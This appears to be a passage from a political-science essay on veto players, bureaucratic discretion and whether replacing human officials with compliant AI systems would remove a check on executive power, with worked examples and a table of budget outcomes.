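Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller showed in "The Core of the Constitution" (1987) how veto players, who must consent to any change of policy, can produce stability. A chamber acting alone may never settle on a policy if a majority can always find something it prefers to the current one. But if the other chamber and the president must also agree, there can be policies that no proposal can displace.

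Hammond and Jack Knott applied this reasoning to agencies in "Who Controls the Bureaucracy?" (1996). Suppose the president wants a pollution limit of 40 units, one chamber wants 45 and the other wants 55, and all three must consent to a new law. An agency with a broad statute can set any limit from 40 to 55 without being overturned, because any change would make at least one of the three worse off. If it sets the limit at 60, all three prefer 55 and can agree to overrule it. The agency has this freedom because the three disagree, and it would lose it if they all wanted 45.

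Replacing the official with an AI that obeyed the president would transfer this freedom to the president without giving Congress or the voters any more of it. He would set the limit at 40. Both chambers would prefer 45, but he could veto a bill to raise it, and they might not be able to override him.

An official who can refuse to carry out a change adds another veto. In the flood-defence example, three majority votes moved the budget from a reasonable compromise, (5, 3), to one that all three voters liked much less. The table shows where the same proposals would have stopped if an official had blocked every change that took the budget further from her own ideal.

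| The official's ideal budget | Where the proposals stop |
|---|---|
| No official has a veto | (10.4, −11.3) |
| (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| (0, 5.7) | (0, 5.7) |
| (5, 9), the same as voter C's | (10.4, 11.4) |

The official at (5, 3) blocks every move from there and protects the voters from the entire sequence. The one at (0, 5.7) accepts the first proposal and then blocks any move away from it. The one who agrees with voter C accepts two proposals and blocks only the last. Voters A and B then want to return to the original compromise, but she refuses because it is slightly further from her ideal than the current budget of (10.4, 11.4). They can change the budget only by proposing one she prefers, such as (5, 9).

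Each of these officials prevents the worst result, so human refusal does limit what an agenda-setter can achieve. But the policy it protects depends on the official's own views and on the policy in place when she first objected. If her ideal budget lies inside the triangle formed by the voters' ideal points, it is the only one that can survive every possible proposal. From any other budget, she and two of the voters can find a change that all three prefer. A moderate official may improve the outcome, but she was not chosen for her policy views.

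A veto also does not always protect people from a bad policy. Suppose the budget is already (10.4, −11.3) and the official's ideal is (10, −12). All three voters want to return to (5, 3), but she can veto the change.

### Removing a veto or removing a safeguard

People who favour a compliant AI can argue that it removes resistance from unelected officials. Their argument does not require a popular will, because an official who blocks a minister's lawful orders also weakens the fair procedure that gave her authority and the voters' control over her. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) quotes Max Weber's description of the ideal civil servant, who would carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". A machine would have no contrary convictions to overcome, and a minister whose orders it carried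 out exactly could not blame her staff for the results.

This argument works only if the machine obeys and reports truthfully, and voters can find out what the minister ordered. Complete logs could help a great deal, as the Commerce Department's records did in the census case. But logs that only the government can read mostly help the government control its machines. Courts or legislators must also be able to stop an unlawful order before it does serious harm, which is harder when an instruction reaches every office at once.

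The case for keeping human officials is that they supply some of that protection. Schmitz and Bryson say a bureaucracy has two purposes: to carry out legislation faithfully and to preserve the state's long-term ability to serve the public. They think the second depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, so that someone is likely to question a bad instruction. Widespread automation could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies, even legitimate ones. They don't conclude that governments should avoid AI, since a badly organised agency can improve at one purpose without sacrificing the other.

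Officials can also notice when a rule does not fit a case. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that automated systems mishandle unusual cases and weaken citizens' claims to individual consideration, and recommends that AI support human officials without replacing them. That recommendation seems particularly wise for decisions such as judging who would go cold without an allowance, but it also keeps the official's veto and its disadvantages.

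Defenders of that veto have to assume that officials use it against abuses more often than against policies they merely dislike. There is little systematic evidence for this, just as Kupor offered little for his claim that officials often sabotage the president. Goodwin and Salem cite the career official whose disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's withholding of military aid to Ukraine. That is a strong example of why insiders matter, but the official informed others and did not block the policy. Disclosure is much easier to defend than a general power to refuse, because it let elected members of Congress decide what to do instead of giving officials the last word. Automating an agency could easily eliminate such disclosures, because there may be nobody inside to notice that anything is wrong.

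How often majority preferences cycle also affects the balance. An official who blocks a new policy frustrates most people if they have a stable preference for it, but if majority preferences cycle, her refusal may stop a skilful agenda-setter from leading voters to an outcome they all dislike. She may not be able to tell which situation she is in, and neither can the people who want to replace her.

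Part of the protection that a large workforce now provides is delay, which does not depend on officials' opinions of a policy. A law could restore some of this delay by requiring agencies to publish any change to an AI system's instructions and wait 30 days before applying it, except in emergencies. But the wait would also slow urgent reforms, and a minister who could declare an emergency at will could avoid it entirely.

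A compliant executor, by definition, carries out only valid instructions, so somebody also has to decide how the machine identifies them. If it treats every order from the president as valid, it will carry out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones. If the president's lawyers write the test for validity, it may still carry out unlawful orders that they have declared lawful. If judges or Congress write the test, the machine will sometimes refuse the president's orders, and he will again face a veto he cannot remove.
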